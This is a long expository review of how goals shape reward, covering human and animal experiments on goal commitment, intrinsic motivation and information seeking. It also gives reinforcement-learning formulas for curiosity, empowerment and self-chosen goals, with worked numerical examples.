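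If a goal can turn a picture into a reward, the brain needs a rule for which pictures count. Molinaro and Collins (2026), in *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, propose that people first hold the goal in working memory, the small store that also keeps a phone number in mind, and compare each outcome with it. If the goals have something in common, people replace them with a simpler rule, such as "purple is good", which the paper calls a compressed reward function. With practice the rule moves to long-term memory, and people can apply it without effort, which frees working memory for learning the task. Molinaro and Collins compare this to a chess beginner who at first remembers particular winning positions and later looks for control of the centre.

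They tested the first part of the proposal with 54 students, using the task with six images and three keys, but with one to four pairs of goal and nongoal pictures in each block. Only one pair mattered on any trial, and its labels appeared every time, so the students never had to remember the other pairs. But they learned worse in blocks with more pairs, even though they recognised the goal pictures just as well. The students seem to have been trying to keep track of the whole set of goals.

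More pictures could also simply confuse people. The second experiment, with 51 students, therefore used eight figures, four of them goals, in every block of this kind. The figures differed in shape, colour and whether they were filled in. In some blocks, one feature identified the goals; for instance, all the filled figures might be goals. In others, the goals could be a filled orange diamond, a filled green circle, an empty green diamond and an empty orange circle, so people had to consider all three features. Students chose the right key about 8 percentage points more often when a simple rule was available, although nobody had told them to look for one.

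Part of this advantage could come from the goals being easier to recognise, because students made more mistakes in collecting them when there was no simple rule. But the advantage remained when Molinaro and Collins took these mistakes into account. Students who collected goal pictures faster in one kind of block than in another also tended to learn better in that kind of block. This fits the idea that easy recognition frees memory for learning, but better learning could also cause the faster collecting, since people who have learned the right key expect the goal picture and can react to it sooner.

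In another of their experiments, showing the same goal pictures more often did not improve learning when there were too many to hold in memory. This is some evidence against the view that a picture gains value only by being repeatedly paired with success. In a further experiment, people learned less well when a picture was a goal on some trials and a nongoal on others. Molinaro and Collins take this as evidence that people build a lasting reward function, but the same result would occur if each picture kept some value from earlier trials.

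Compression may also change what people pursue. Molinaro and Collins connect it to *value capture*, a philosophical term for coming to pursue a simple measure at the expense of the richer values it stands for. A compressed rule is easy to learn from, but it may leave out something that mattered in the original goal.

### Selecting a goal and pursuing it

In their review of goals and learning, Molinaro and Collins draw on findings like these to redefine reward as a signal that measures how well an agent is doing with respect to its current goal. For example, two skiers may be on the same slope, one looking for a friend and the other racing. Reaching the friend is rewarding for the first, and a fast time is rewarding for the second. The goal also affects which actions they consider, since only the racer has to pass through the gates.

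The definition makes it important to explain how people select goals. Molinaro and Collins suggest that people learn a goal's value from having reached it before, infer it from what they know, or adopt it from others who pursue the goal. Someone might want to become a doctor because of the salary, or because a parent is one. Reaching a goal can make people more likely to select it again. They suggest that compulsive drug use may work this way, with the drug boosting reward and so strengthening the goal of getting more of the drug.

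*Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014), by Randall O'Reilly and colleagues, divides goal-driven cognition into two phases, goal selection and goal engagement, and proposes that the brain values things differently in each. Psychologists call similar theories *Rubicon models*, after the river Julius Caesar crossed when he committed himself to civil war. Before committing to a goal, people weigh costs and benefits and tend to be cautious. Afterwards, they concentrate on how to reach it and become more optimistic about succeeding.

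Committing to a goal helps a planner by letting it reason backwards. Someone who has decided on lasagne can start from the finished dish and work out what it requires, rather than comparing all possible plans. O'Reilly and colleagues argue that this makes planning much more manageable.

Reward and goals influence each other in different phases. Expected reward first helps the cook choose lasagne, and once the cook has committed to it, finding the right pasta becomes a success.

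### Does the brain compute a general value?

These theories assume that the brain can put quite different things on one scale. The formula for the goal bonus, for example, adds success to points. Hayden and Niv, in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021), doubt that the brain usually puts things on a common scale. They use "value" to mean the worth of a single item in a common currency, which is closer to reward than to value in reinforcement learning.

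They argue that most decisions don't need such a number. A very thirsty person offered an orange or a car may take the orange, and a person who has to get somewhere will take the car, without either working out what an orange is worth. When two options are very similar, people can choose at random or repeat an earlier choice. People can also use simple rules, such as comparing options on one feature and moving to the next only if the first doesn't settle the choice. Such a rule can reproduce the choices Allais described, which no utility function fits.

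Hayden and Niv also use an old puzzle about gambling. A coin is tossed until it lands heads. The prize is $1 if this happens on the first toss, $2 on the second, $4 on the third, and so on. The prize doubles each time its probability halves, so every possible toss adds 50 cents to the average prize, making the average infinite. Yet people won't pay even $10 to play. In 1738, the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli suggested that this is because each extra dollar matters less than the one before. According to Hayden and Niv, the value of extra dollars would have to fall so quickly to explain people's reluctance that the theory would no longer fit their other choices, and accounts based on simple rules do better.

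Brain recordings don't settle the question, because activity that rises with value may reflect attention, preference, or how vigorously the animal is about to act. Frömer and colleagues' scans are a good illustration, since activity that would normally pass for a reward signal turned out to depend on the task. On the other hand, the same scans also contained a response to attractive products that did not depend on the task, as a general value signal would predict. (It might still reflect attention or a pleasant feeling.)

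Hayden and Niv suggest that the brain learns policies directly, rather than learning values. If pressing the left lever brings juice, a monkey could become more likely to press it again without storing how much juice is worth. This would be a problem for the idea that goals summarise a general scale of value, because there might be no such scale. But the monkey would still need some signal that the juice was good, and the argument leaves open whether a goal can provide it. Hayden and Niv also accept that the brain can calculate values when it needs to.

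### Sticking to a goal

If a goal makes its own achievement rewarding, people should sometimes stick to it even when something better comes along. Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024), in *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, studied this with a fishing game. Thirty people filled nets with octopus, crab or fish, and got a reward only when a net was full. A net could hold only one kind of seafood, so switching kinds meant emptying it. The amount of each kind on offer drifted over time and occasionally jumped.

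Holton and colleagues compared the players with a computer model that played nearly optimally by simulating future offers. People stuck with their current catch for longer than the model did, and the gap grew as the net filled. They also became less responsive to better offers for other seafood, but still noticed when the supply of their own catch collapsed. In a separate memory test, they were better at recalling where the symbol for their current catch had appeared on the screen. Those with the largest memory advantage also tended to stick with their catch the most.

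In the scanner, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked progress towards a full net, even between decisions. Holton and colleagues then gave the game to 23 people with brain damage (26 according to the abstract). The five with damage in this area were less reluctant to switch, and filled their nets faster than the other patients and about as fast as healthy people of the same age. The group is small, but the result suggests that this area helps cause the persistence.

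Players who switch lose what they have already caught, so they might persist because they dislike wasting their investment, whatever their goal. Other experiments make this less likely to be the full explanation. *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* (Holton, Niv and Jill O'Reilly, 2025) describes an experiment in which adults and children chose between two goals and learned the costs either before or after choosing. Those who learned the costs afterwards tended to stay with their choice, although they had not yet invested anything. Molinaro and Collins report a similar result from a game in which people headed for one of two equally distant targets and typically kept going towards it even when a disturbance pushed them closer to the other.

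This persistence doesn't show that the goal had become a reward. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly give three reasons why persistence might be useful. It saves the effort of reconsidering, and it protects a plan from temptation, as when somebody who has decided to cook walks past a takeaway. In both cases, people could persist simply because they pay less attention to the alternatives. The third reason is that progress towards a concrete target can keep a person going when the true benefits are distant or hard to measure. For example, people may play football for exercise and company, but want to score during the match. Only this third reason requires the goal to produce reward of its own.

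The fishing game mainly supports the attention explanation. As the net filled, the ventral striatum stopped responding to the value of the alternatives but kept responding to the current catch. Holton and colleagues list when and how goals become rewarding as an open question. Better evidence for the third reason comes from children, who may work hard on a tower of blocks, get upset if somebody interrupts, and knock it down as soon as it is finished.

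### Borrowed or original value

A defender of reward could accept all these results and still deny that goals are an original source of reward. People who follow an experimenter's instructions may want approval, money or a feeling of competence, and the goal may be only a means to those ends. Rigoli makes this point about the Stroop task, in which people respond to words printed in distracting colours. Participants aim to respond correctly, but they may attach no value to the words and simply want to avoid boredom or impress the experimenter.

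Payment is the easiest of these sources to exclude, because the students in Molinaro and Collins's picture experiments received course credit for taking part, not for each goal picture. Past success can't fully explain the results either, because people learned from pictures that were new on every trial and so had no stored value. But a new picture could still gain value through planning. A student who knows that the goal picture means "correct", and who likes being correct, can work out at once that seeing the picture is good.

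Parkinson and colleagues' experiment, in which rats still worked for a light after the sugar solution it signalled had lost its appeal, suggests a way to test this. With people, the equivalent would be to remove the approval or payment that a goal might serve and see whether they still pursue the goal. The experiment could go as follows:

1. Participants adopt a new picture as their goal, but do not get to see it as an outcome yet, so it can't acquire stored value from success.
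2. One group then learns that payment is fixed, that nobody will see the results, and that success depends on luck and says nothing about ability. A second group keeps all these incentives. A third also keeps them but switches to a different goal picture.
3. Everyone can now press a key to bring up the original picture, which no longer gives any information about whether a response was correct.

If the picture's value is borrowed from the incentives, the first group should press less than the second. If the value comes from the goal itself, the first group should press about as much as the second, and the third should press less because the picture is no longer its goal. A scan could also show whether the picture still produces a reward-like signal in the first group. If the first group gave up the goal after the incentives ended, that would also suggest that the goal had been a means to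 the incentives.

The feeling of success is the hardest source of value to remove. A person who no longer cares about money, praise or ability may still enjoy completing what they set out to do. The goal would still determine which event produces that feeling, so changing the goal would change what is rewarding. This contradicts the claim that goals only describe desires, even if people are born liking success. The goal's value could still be called borrowed, because every goal would be a way of getting the same feeling.

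## What makes an activity rewarding in itself?

Around 1950, the psychologist Harry Harlow gave rhesus monkeys a mechanical puzzle. To open it, a monkey had to pull out a pin, undo a hook and lift a hasp. The monkeys learned to do this and kept doing it, although they never got any food for it.

The leading theories of the time had trouble explaining behaviour like this. Behaviourists explained behaviour by external reinforcement, and Hull's drive-reduction theory explained it by bodily needs. According to *Beyond Reinforcement* (2019), a retrospective on the psychologist Edward Deci's early work, neither approach could account for play and exploration, which seemed to occur spontaneously. Adding a drive to handle objects would have been awkward, because a drive like hunger comes from a shortage, and a monkey with an unopened puzzle isn't short of anything. It was simpler to suppose that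 the activity was itself rewarding.

Deci and Ryan made this idea part of self-determination theory, which holds that people need to feel competent (effective at what they do) and autonomous (acting by their own choice), and that they enjoy activities that meet these needs. *The effects of choice on intrinsic motivation and related outcomes* (2008), a meta-analysis (a statistical summary) of 41 studies, supports the part about autonomy. Giving people a choice increased their intrinsic motivation, effort and performance. Choices irrelevant to what people were learning increased intrinsic motivation more than choices between activities did, so the benefit doesn't come only from picking a more suitable task.

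### Does payment weaken interest?

Deci's 1971 experiment suggested that paying people for an activity they find rewarding in itself can leave them less interested in it after the payments stop, rather than returning them to their earlier level of interest. Students worked on a puzzle in three sessions, and in the second Deci paid one group for their solutions. In each session he also left the students alone for a few minutes to continue with the puzzle or do something else. In the third session, the students who had been paid spent less of this free time on the puzzle than they had in the first.

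In 1973 Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett found that preschool children who drew for a promised reward were less interested in drawing afterwards. Children who got an unexpected reward stayed as interested as those who got nothing.

Deci and Ryan explain such results by what the reward means to the person. A promised payment can feel like control, which reduces autonomy, while people who are praised feel competent because they learn that they are doing well. Lepper and colleagues thought instead that people infer their own motives from the circumstances, so a child who has drawn pictures for a prize concludes that the prize was the reason for drawing.

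*A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) combined 128 studies. *When do extrinsic rewards undermine intrinsic motivation?* (Lehtivuori, 2023) combined 142 randomised laboratory experiments. The table shows how rewards affected how much people chose to do the activity once nobody was offering a reward. The effect size, $d$, is the difference between the rewarded and unrewarded groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

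| Type of reward | Deci and colleagues | Lehtivuori |
|---|---|---|
| For doing the task | −0.40 | −0.42 |
| For finishing it | −0.36 | −0.48 |
| For doing it well | −0.28 | −0.24 |
| Positive feedback | 0.33 | 0.33 |

If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect of −0.40 means the average rewarded person scores lower than about 66% of the unrewarded group. Lehtivuori found no clear effect for unexpected rewards (−0.04) or for rewards that did not depend on doing the task (0.10). The two reviews probably share many experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Lehtivuori also included only published articles, and experiments that find no effect are less likely to be published.

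Payment has less effect on how interesting people say the activity is. In Lehtivuori's analysis, rewards for doing a task lowered reported interest only slightly ($d = -0.16$), and rewards for doing it well raised reported interest ($d = 0.11$). If payment made the activity itself less rewarding, people would probably say they enjoyed it less.

Prediction errors alone don't explain the drop in free choice either. Suppose solving a puzzle gives 1 unit of enjoyment and a payment adds another. The learned value of solving rises to 2, and when the payments end, negative errors bring it back towards 1, but no lower. Someone who learned only in this way would at first be more eager to solve puzzles than before the payments began. Either the enjoyment must fall, or something else must put people off.

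Goswami and Urminsky (2017), in *The dynamic effect of incentives on postreward task engagement*, suggest that people do less of a task after payments end because they want a break. They tracked people for longer and found that engagement dropped immediately after the payments ended, then returned to its original level or rose above it. The drop was smaller when the task was easier or the payment larger. An experimenter who watched for only a few minutes might record the drop and miss the recovery. This explanation also fits the finding that unexpected rewards don't reduce engagement, because people who don't expect a reward have no reason to work harder for it.

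Disappointment at not getting expected pay could also make people perform worse. Esteves-Sorenson and Broce (2022), in *Do Monetary Incentives Undermine Performance on Intrinsically Enjoyable Tasks?*, reviewed more than 100 earlier tests and concluded that typical experiments reported too few measures of performance. In their own field experiment, people received pay for an interesting activity in one session and unexpectedly got none in the next. A standard economic model explained output, productivity and the number of people who quit better than a loss of interest did. They found weaker evidence that the quality of the work suffered because people had expected pay.

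Outside the laboratory, intrinsic motivation and payment often coexist. *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance* (2014) combined 183 samples totalling 212,468 people and found that intrinsic motivation predicted performance whether or not there were incentives. It predicted the quality of work better than incentives did, while incentives better predicted its quantity. In workplaces, Lehtivuori found almost no correlation (0.05) between performance-related pay and intrinsic motivation, and a slightly negative one (−0.10) where employees saw the pay as controlling. These are only correlations, and people who enjoy their work may choose different kinds of jobs.

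The effect of a reward may also depend on how interested somebody already is. The main idea of *The role of rewards in motivation* (Bardach and Murayama, 2025) is that learning can sustain itself. The more people know about a subject, the more gaps they notice in their knowledge, the more the subject matters to them, and the more easily they learn the next thing. A badge or a payment can get an uninterested student to start, but it may interrupt this loop once it is running. This change in effect would reconcile many of the findings, but Bardach and Murayama propose it without demonstrating it.

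Money and the enjoyment of learning activate the same brain network, particularly the ventral striatum, so the brain may process both kinds of reward in much the same way. This doesn't explain what the brain would have to compute to find a puzzle enjoyable.

### Novelty and surprise

Deci and Ryan describe the need for competence in words, while Lintunen, Ady and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence*, match different meanings of competence with reward formulas from reinforcement learning. One meaning is that a person's actions have effects. For example, a baby who shakes a rattle can enjoy the noise even without meaning to make it.

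Before adding effects, consider a reward for novelty alone. If $N(s)$ is the number of times the agent has visited state $s$, a common formula is

$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

If an agent's reward for visiting a place is one divided by the square root of its number of visits there, the first visit earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1, so the agent moves on to places it knows less well. This fails when the agent can always find something new. A television screen full of random noise almost never shows the same picture twice, so nearly every picture counts as a first visit, and the agent can sit in front of it forever, earning about 1 at each step.

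A formula called RIDE adds the agent's own effects:

$$r = \frac{\lVert \phi(s') - \phi(s)\rVert}{\sqrt{N(s')}}$$

Here $s$ and $s'$ are the states before and after an action, and $\phi$ (phi) turns each state into a list of features. The agent learns to keep the features that its actions affect and ignore the rest, which should include noise on a screen. If the agent moves a box by one unit and reaches a state for the fourth time, it gets a reward of 0.5.

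Lintunen and colleagues note that this fits the original idea of *effectance*, the satisfaction of having an effect, which the psychologist Robert White tied to novelty in 1959. Recent versions of self-determination theory don't require novelty. That seems closer to how people and monkeys behave, because Harlow's monkeys kept opening a puzzle that was no longer new to them.

Another approach is to reward surprise. The agent predicts the next state, and its reward is the size of its error:

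$$r = \lVert \hat{s}' - s' \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat{s}'$ is the predicted state. Early curious agents used rewards of this kind, and in 2017 Deepak Pathak and colleagues used them to get agents to explore video games such as *Super Mario Bros.* Random noise is a problem here too, because the agent can never learn to predict it, so the error never goes away. Pathak and colleagues tried to avoid this by having the agent predict only features related to its own actions. A button that switches the screen to a random picture could still trap such an agent, because the agent causes the change but can't predict the result.

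### Learning progress

A better reward is the fall in the error, or *learning progress*:

$$r = e_{\text{before}} - e_{\text{now}}$$

Suppose an agent can watch a noisy screen or work on a puzzle it can learn. Its error starts at 1.0 on both. After some practice, its error is still 1.0 on the screen but has fallen to 0.8 on the puzzle.

| Activity | Error before | Error now | Reward for prediction error | Reward for learning progress |
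|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy screen | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Puzzle | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error prefers the screen, and practising the puzzle strengthens this preference. If the agent is rewarded for learning progress instead, it prefers the puzzle until it can predict it perfectly. Progress then stops, and the agent looks for something else to learn.

Noisy errors make progress harder to measure than this example suggests, and Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, identifies them as the main challenge for methods of this kind. Suppose the measured error on the screen alternates between 0.9 and 1.1. Progress is then 0.2 on one step and −0.2 on the next, which averages to 0. But some systems reward the absolute size of the change, so that the agent returns to skills it is forgetting. The agent then gets a reward of 0.2 from the screen at every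 step, as much as from the puzzle. It therefore has to average its errors over many attempts before comparing them, which makes it slower to notice real progress.

Learning progress also gives an agent no reason to persist through a long period without improvement. If an agent needs fifty failed attempts before it begins to understand a puzzle, it earns no reward during those attempts. The formula also doesn't distinguish useful skills from useless ones, since an agent could make steady progress at memorising the telephone directory.

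People seem to care about progress. Gershman cites experiments in which adults and four-year-olds preferred tasks they were getting better at over tasks that were too easy or too hard. This is harder to explain with a simple reward for surprise, because the hardest task would often be the most surprising.

### Empowerment

An agent may also find it rewarding to have control over what happens next. *Empowerment* measures how well it can control its environment and sense that control. If the agent follows one of its skills $g$ from state $s_0$ and ends up in state $s_f$, a system called Variational Intrinsic Control gives it the reward

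$$r = \log q(g \mid s_0, s_f) - \log p(g \mid s_0)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the agent chooses this skill, and $q$ is the probability that an observer would assign to the skill after seeing only the two states. The first term favours skills with recognisable results, and the second favours having many different skills.

For example, an agent in the middle of a room has four skills and chooses each a quarter of the time. If each skill takes it to a different corner, the observer can always identify the skill. With logarithms to base 2, the reward is $0 - (-2) = 2$ bits. If two of the skills lead to one corner and the other two to another, the observer has to guess between two skills, and the reward falls to 1 bit. If all four skills leave the agent facing the same noisy screen, the reward is 0, because the final state contains no information about which skill it used.

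A related system, Diversity Is All You Need, chooses skills at random and rewards the agent for making the current skill recognisable. Simulated bodies trained this way learned to run, walk, hop, flip and glide without a specific reward for any of these movements. There is also evidence that empowerment affects how people explore a creative video game.

However, an agent that maximised only empowerment would increase the number of things it could do without preferring any particular outcome. The measure also depends on which differences the observer can detect. Four skills that leave the agent in positions a millimetre apart could score the full 2 bits if the observer's sensors were precise enough. The second term is meant to keep the range of skills wide, but Lintunen and colleagues note that in practice the range may still shrink to a few.

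### Agents that set their own goals

An agent with a reward for novelty, surprise or progress need not have any goal in the target sense. One way to give it goals is to let an interesting event become something to bring about. In a system that Barto, Singh and a colleague described in 2004, the agent acquires a new skill whenever it first notices a salient event, such as a light turning on. It then learns how to make that event happen from other situations. The reward for success is roughly

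$$r \propto 1 - P(s' \mid s)$$

where $P$ measures how confidently the agent expected to get from $s$ to $s'$ at once by using the skill. An unexpected success earns a lot and a reliable one almost nothing, so the agent loses interest after mastering the skill. But the programmers decided in advance which events were salient, so the agent learned to reach goals from a list they had written.

A system called RIG, short for *reinforcement learning with imagined goals*, can generate goals more freely. It compresses what the agent observes into a short list of numbers, then picks a point in this space as the goal. The reward depends on how close the agent gets:

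$$r = -\lVert \phi(s') - \phi(g)\rVert_A$$

Here $g$ is the goal and $A$ is a matrix that weights some dimensions more than others. This resembles the distance between goal and outcome in Latent Goal Analysis, except that here the goal comes first and the agent computes its reward from it.

If the agent could choose its goals to maximise this reward, it would choose to be where it already is. It would then always succeed and learn nothing. So it needs a separate standard for choosing goals, and learning progress can provide one. In a system called CURIOUS, a simulated robot arm divides its goals into groups, or modules, and chooses module $i$ with probability

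$$p_i = \frac{\varepsilon}{N} + (1-\varepsilon)\frac{|LP_i|}{\sum_j |LP_j|}$$

$LP_i$ is the recent change in its success rate on goals of that kind, $N$ is the number of modules, and $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) is a share of attempts that it spreads evenly over all of them. With four modules and $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, the choices might be:

| Goals | Success rate before | Success rate now | Chance of choosing |
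|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 0.98 | 0.98 | 5% |
| Push a cube | 0.4 | 0.6 | 58% |
| Lift a cube | 0.7 | 0.6 | 32% |
| Stack two cubes | 0 | 0 | 5% |

The arm mostly practises pushing, which it is learning, and lifting, which it is forgetting. It rarely practises reaching, which it has mastered, or stacking, which is still too difficult. When it stops improving at pushing, it will drop that too. In this sense the arm chooses and abandons its own goals, though the programmers defined the modules.

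Other systems generate new environments to practise in, each with its own reward function. One of them, OMNI-EPIC, looks for tasks that are new, solvable and interesting. It relies on models of what people find interesting, so its standard for choosing goals comes partly from people.

### Is competence one need or several?

According to Lintunen and colleagues, these formulas make it possible to ask whether "competence" refers to one need or several. Learning progress fits three of its meanings: finding a good opportunity to use a skill, doing something that demands a certain level of skill, and getting better. But having an effect, performing well at a task one has chosen, and acquiring more kinds of skill have different formulas. A person could want one without the others. For instance, an expert pianist may enjoy playing a familiar piece well without improving or learning a new one.

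The formulas also show that an agent can feel competent only if it can recognise which events its own actions caused and tell one skill from another. Self-determination theory usually takes these abilities for granted. Lintunen and colleagues do not claim that people use any of these formulas, and call for experiments to test which ones match human behaviour.

They also point out that this kind of research tends to assume that a reward function can define every goal. They do not dispute the assumption, but the results on Markov rewards suggest that it limits the goals an agent can set itself. An agent that can only invent Markov rewards will never set itself the goal of using a different lever for each lamp, and even rewards that depend on past events would not let it adopt the goal of always being *able* to return home.

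### Gershman's subjective functions

Gershman tries to specify a single standard that an agent could use to choose all its goals. He calls such a standard a *subjective function* because it depends on the agent as well as the world. For example, two people given the same puzzle may have different reasons to try it if only one of them has solved it before.

In his main example, each goal $g$ is a state. Reaching it earns a reward of 1 and every other state earns 0, so choosing a goal means choosing a reward function. The agent then judges each goal by the prediction errors $\delta_t$ it can expect while pursuing it:

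$$U_g(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \delta_t\right] = V_g(s) - \hat{V}_g(s)$$

$V_g$ is the value the agent would actually get by pursuing the goal, and $\hat{V}_g$ is its present estimate of that value. The two sides are equal because the later estimates cancel over a whole run, as the potentials do in potential-based shaping, leaving only the first estimate. The result holds if the estimates are bounded and stay fixed, or nearly fixed, while the agent adds up the errors.

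Suppose an agent can choose among four puzzles:

| Puzzle | Value it expects | Value it would get | Expected prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already mastered | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Just within reach | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Easier-looking than it is | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.3 |

An agent that chose goals by value would solve the mastered puzzle again and again, whereas Gershman's agent chooses the one just within reach. Once it has learned to expect 0.7 from that puzzle, the expected error is 0 and the agent moves on. But while it works on a puzzle, its estimate for the starting state is fixed, so the best way to increase $U_g$ is to increase $V_g$, and the agent pursues the goal as efficiently as an ordinary value-maximiser would.

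The sign of the error matters. If a fair coin decides whether the agent reaches a goal, its estimate settles at 0.5. Its errors are then 0.5 and −0.5 equally often and average 0. An agent rewarded for the *size* of its errors would earn 0.5 every time and could keep tossing the coin forever. It might also seek out unpleasant surprises, which Gershman's agent avoids.

Children's play fits this account fairly well. Gershman describes an experiment in which some pencils on a wall were easy to reach and others required a jump. Most four- and five-year-olds who had to fetch a pencil took an easy one, but those invited to play preferred the ones they had to jump for. In another task, all the children who had to fetch stickers walked straight to them, while most of those who were playing followed a spiral marked on the floor. The children who were playing seemed to set themselves a harder goal and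 then pursue it sensibly. Gershman suggests that such goals teach children about their own abilities. But the results would be the same if learning progress were itself rewarding, or if children simply liked jumping.

There is also some evidence that people value good surprises for their own sake. In a gambling experiment, recent prediction errors strongly predicted how happy people said they were from moment to moment. People tend to prefer payments that increase over time, even when the total is lower.

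It is less clear how an agent could use Gershman's formula. To predict that a puzzle will bring a good surprise, the agent must know that its estimate is too low. But if it knows that, it should raise the estimate, and then it no longer expects a surprise. It needs a second source of information, perhaps experience of how quickly it has improved at similar puzzles. Gershman acknowledges that the framework is not yet a practical algorithm.

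Pessimism is another problem. An agent that expects too little gets more good surprises, like a student who always expects to fail. Gershman replies that slowing down learning to keep the errors large would reduce the value the agent actually obtains. That would deter only an agent that also cares about value, so he proposes a mixture:

$$\alpha V_g + (1-\alpha)\,U_g = V_g - (1-\alpha)\,\hat{V}_g$$

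With $\alpha$ (alpha) at 0.5, the puzzle within reach scores 0.55 and the mastered one 0.45, so the agent still prefers to learn. Once it has learned the new puzzle, that puzzle's score falls to 0.35, and the agent may return to the puzzle it mastered first.

The mixture also matters for goals that people want to keep pursuing. Gershman cites the decision to have a baby as a choice that radically changes what a person finds rewarding. But if parents cared only about good surprises, they would lose interest in their child's well-being once they expected it. With $\alpha$ above 0, the goal still motivates them somewhat, because of the value of the child being well rather than surprise.

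## Is information sought for its own sake?

Programmers can reward a machine for learning, but it is harder to tell whether people and animals find learning rewarding in itself. Information often helps them get other things, such as food or money, and they may want it only for that reason.

Suppose a prize worth 10 is equally likely to be in either of two boxes. Someone who picks a box without knowing where the prize is will win 5 on average. Someone who learns where it is before picking will win 10, so the information is worth 5. But the information is worth nothing to someone who can't choose and simply receives the left box, because they win 5 on average either way.

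This is the *instrumental value* of information, the amount by which it improves the result that a person can expect from choosing well:

$$\mathrm{VOI} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}(U\mid a,x)\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}(U\mid a)$$

Here $a$ is an action, $U$ is how good the result is, and $x$ is what the person might learn. A tip that is right 80% of the time is worth 3, because following it yields 8 on average rather than 5. If the person is already 90% sure that the prize is in the left box, even perfect information is worth only 1. By this measure, information never has negative value to someone who reasons well, because they can always ignore it.

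Information that can't change what an agent will do or get is *non-instrumental*. An agent that cared only about the prize would be indifferent to such information, so it would not give up anything to get it.

### Monkeys that choose early news

Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, offered two monkeys information that they couldn't use to get more water. On each trial, a monkey looked at one of two coloured targets, waited a few seconds, and got a big or a small drink of water. The two sizes were equally likely whichever target it chose. One target was followed by a shape that indicated which drink was coming, and the other by a random shape. Within a few days, one monkey was choosing the informative target about 80% of the time and the other nearly always.

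Knowing the size of the drink might have helped the monkeys prepare for it, for instance by tensing their cheeks. So in a second task, an informative shape always appeared before the water, and the monkeys chose only whether to see it immediately or later. They still preferred to see it immediately. When Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka swapped the meanings of the colours, the monkeys switched to the other colour.

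They also recorded from 47 neurons that they took to be dopamine neurons. These neurons fired more for the informative target than for the random one. If they signalled prediction errors about water alone, they should have responded equally to both, because the targets are worth the same on average. If the big drink is worth 1 and the small one 0, the informative target leads to a shape worth either 1 or 0, averaging 0.5, and the random target leads to a shape worth 0.5. The same neurons also responded to good and bad news about water as dopamine neurons usually do.

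The difference was larger in the monkey with the stronger preference for information. In the other monkey, it was larger in sessions when the monkey chose information more often (a correlation of 0.44). The neurons' responses to water did not vary in this way. Dopamine neurons therefore seem to respond to how much the animal wants the information.

Many other animals make the same choice. *To know or not to know?*, a review by Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2024), reports that pigeons and starlings prefer an informative option even when it yields a fifth as much food. Goldfish, however, have shown no preference. In July 2026, Jennifer Bussell and colleagues reported that thirsty mice also prefer the informative option. The mice could poke their noses into either of two ports with the same chance of water. They chose the port with informative odours 78% of the time, and still preferred it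 when it gave 4 to 6 microlitres less water (Thau, 2026, *Wouldn't you like to know?*).

Information may have had a small practical benefit for the mice by saving them some useless licking. They waited for the odour before licking at the informative port, but started at once at the other. In *Uncertainty modulates visual maps during noninstrumental information demand*, Li, Daddaoua and colleagues (2022) ruled this out for monkeys by showing that putting the spout inside their mouths did not change how they looked for information.

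### Relief, knowledge or good news

Animals may want early news because uncertainty is unpleasant and the news relieves it. Or gaining information may itself be a reward. That reward would be intrinsic by Berlyne's criterion, because it would depend on comparing what the animal knew before with what it knows now, whatever the news is about. A third possibility is that animals enjoy looking forward to a big drink, and want early news because it is sometimes good. The news would then be a means to a more pleasant wait, and its value would come from the water.

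Iigaya, Story and colleagues (2016), in *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice*, developed the last of these ideas. Economists call the pleasure of looking forward to something *savouring*, and its unpleasant counterpart *dread*. If a reward $R$ will arrive at time $T$, the pleasure of anticipating it at an earlier time $t$ is

$$a(t) = R\,e^{-\nu(T-t)}$$

where $\nu$ (nu) determines how steeply anticipation rises as the reward approaches. The value of a cue that announces the reward is then the discounted reward plus all the discounted anticipation during the wait:

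$$Q = R\,e^{-kT} + w\int_0^T e^{-kt}a(t)\,dt, \qquad w = w_0 + c\,|\delta|$$

Here $k$ is the rate of discounting and $w$ is the weight of anticipation. The weight has an ordinary level, $w_0$, and increases with the size of the prediction error $\delta$ that the cue produces. Unexpected good news therefore makes the wait for a reward more enjoyable than it would be if the reward had been certain all along.

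Savouring can't explain the preference for news unless surprise strengthens the savouring. Suppose a reward is worth 1, savouring it adds 0.1 during a short wait and 1 during a long one, and surprise makes savouring four times as strong. This example ignores discounting and dread.

| Option | Short wait | Long wait |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance of reward, no news | 0.55 | 1 |
| Even chance, early news, no boost | 0.55 | 1 |
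| Even chance, early news, with boost | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| Certain reward | 1.1 | 2 |

Without the boost, early news makes no difference on average, because the animal savours either a possible reward at half strength on every trial or, with news, a reward it knows is coming at full strength on half of the trials. With the boost, early news is better. When the wait is long, a 50% chance of reward with early news is better even than a certain reward.

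Some pigeons give up certain food for a 50% chance of food with an early signal of the outcome, but only if the wait is long enough. Some of them peck vigorously after a signal that food is coming, but fairly little when the food was certain. A dislike of uncertainty can't explain the choice, since the certain food involves no uncertainty.

However, a fixed reward for information could also explain why the birds switch from certain food to an even chance with news as the wait grows. Suppose information is worth 0.2 when it arrives and food is worth 1. With almost no wait, certain food is worth 1 and the even chance with news is worth 0.7. If a longer wait discounts certain food to 0.3, the even chance with news is worth 0.35. The two theories differ at still longer waits. Savouring eventually shrinks too, so Iigaya and colleagues predict that the birds will return to the certain food, whereas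 a bird with a fixed reward for information should keep choosing news. No experiment has clearly shown such a return.

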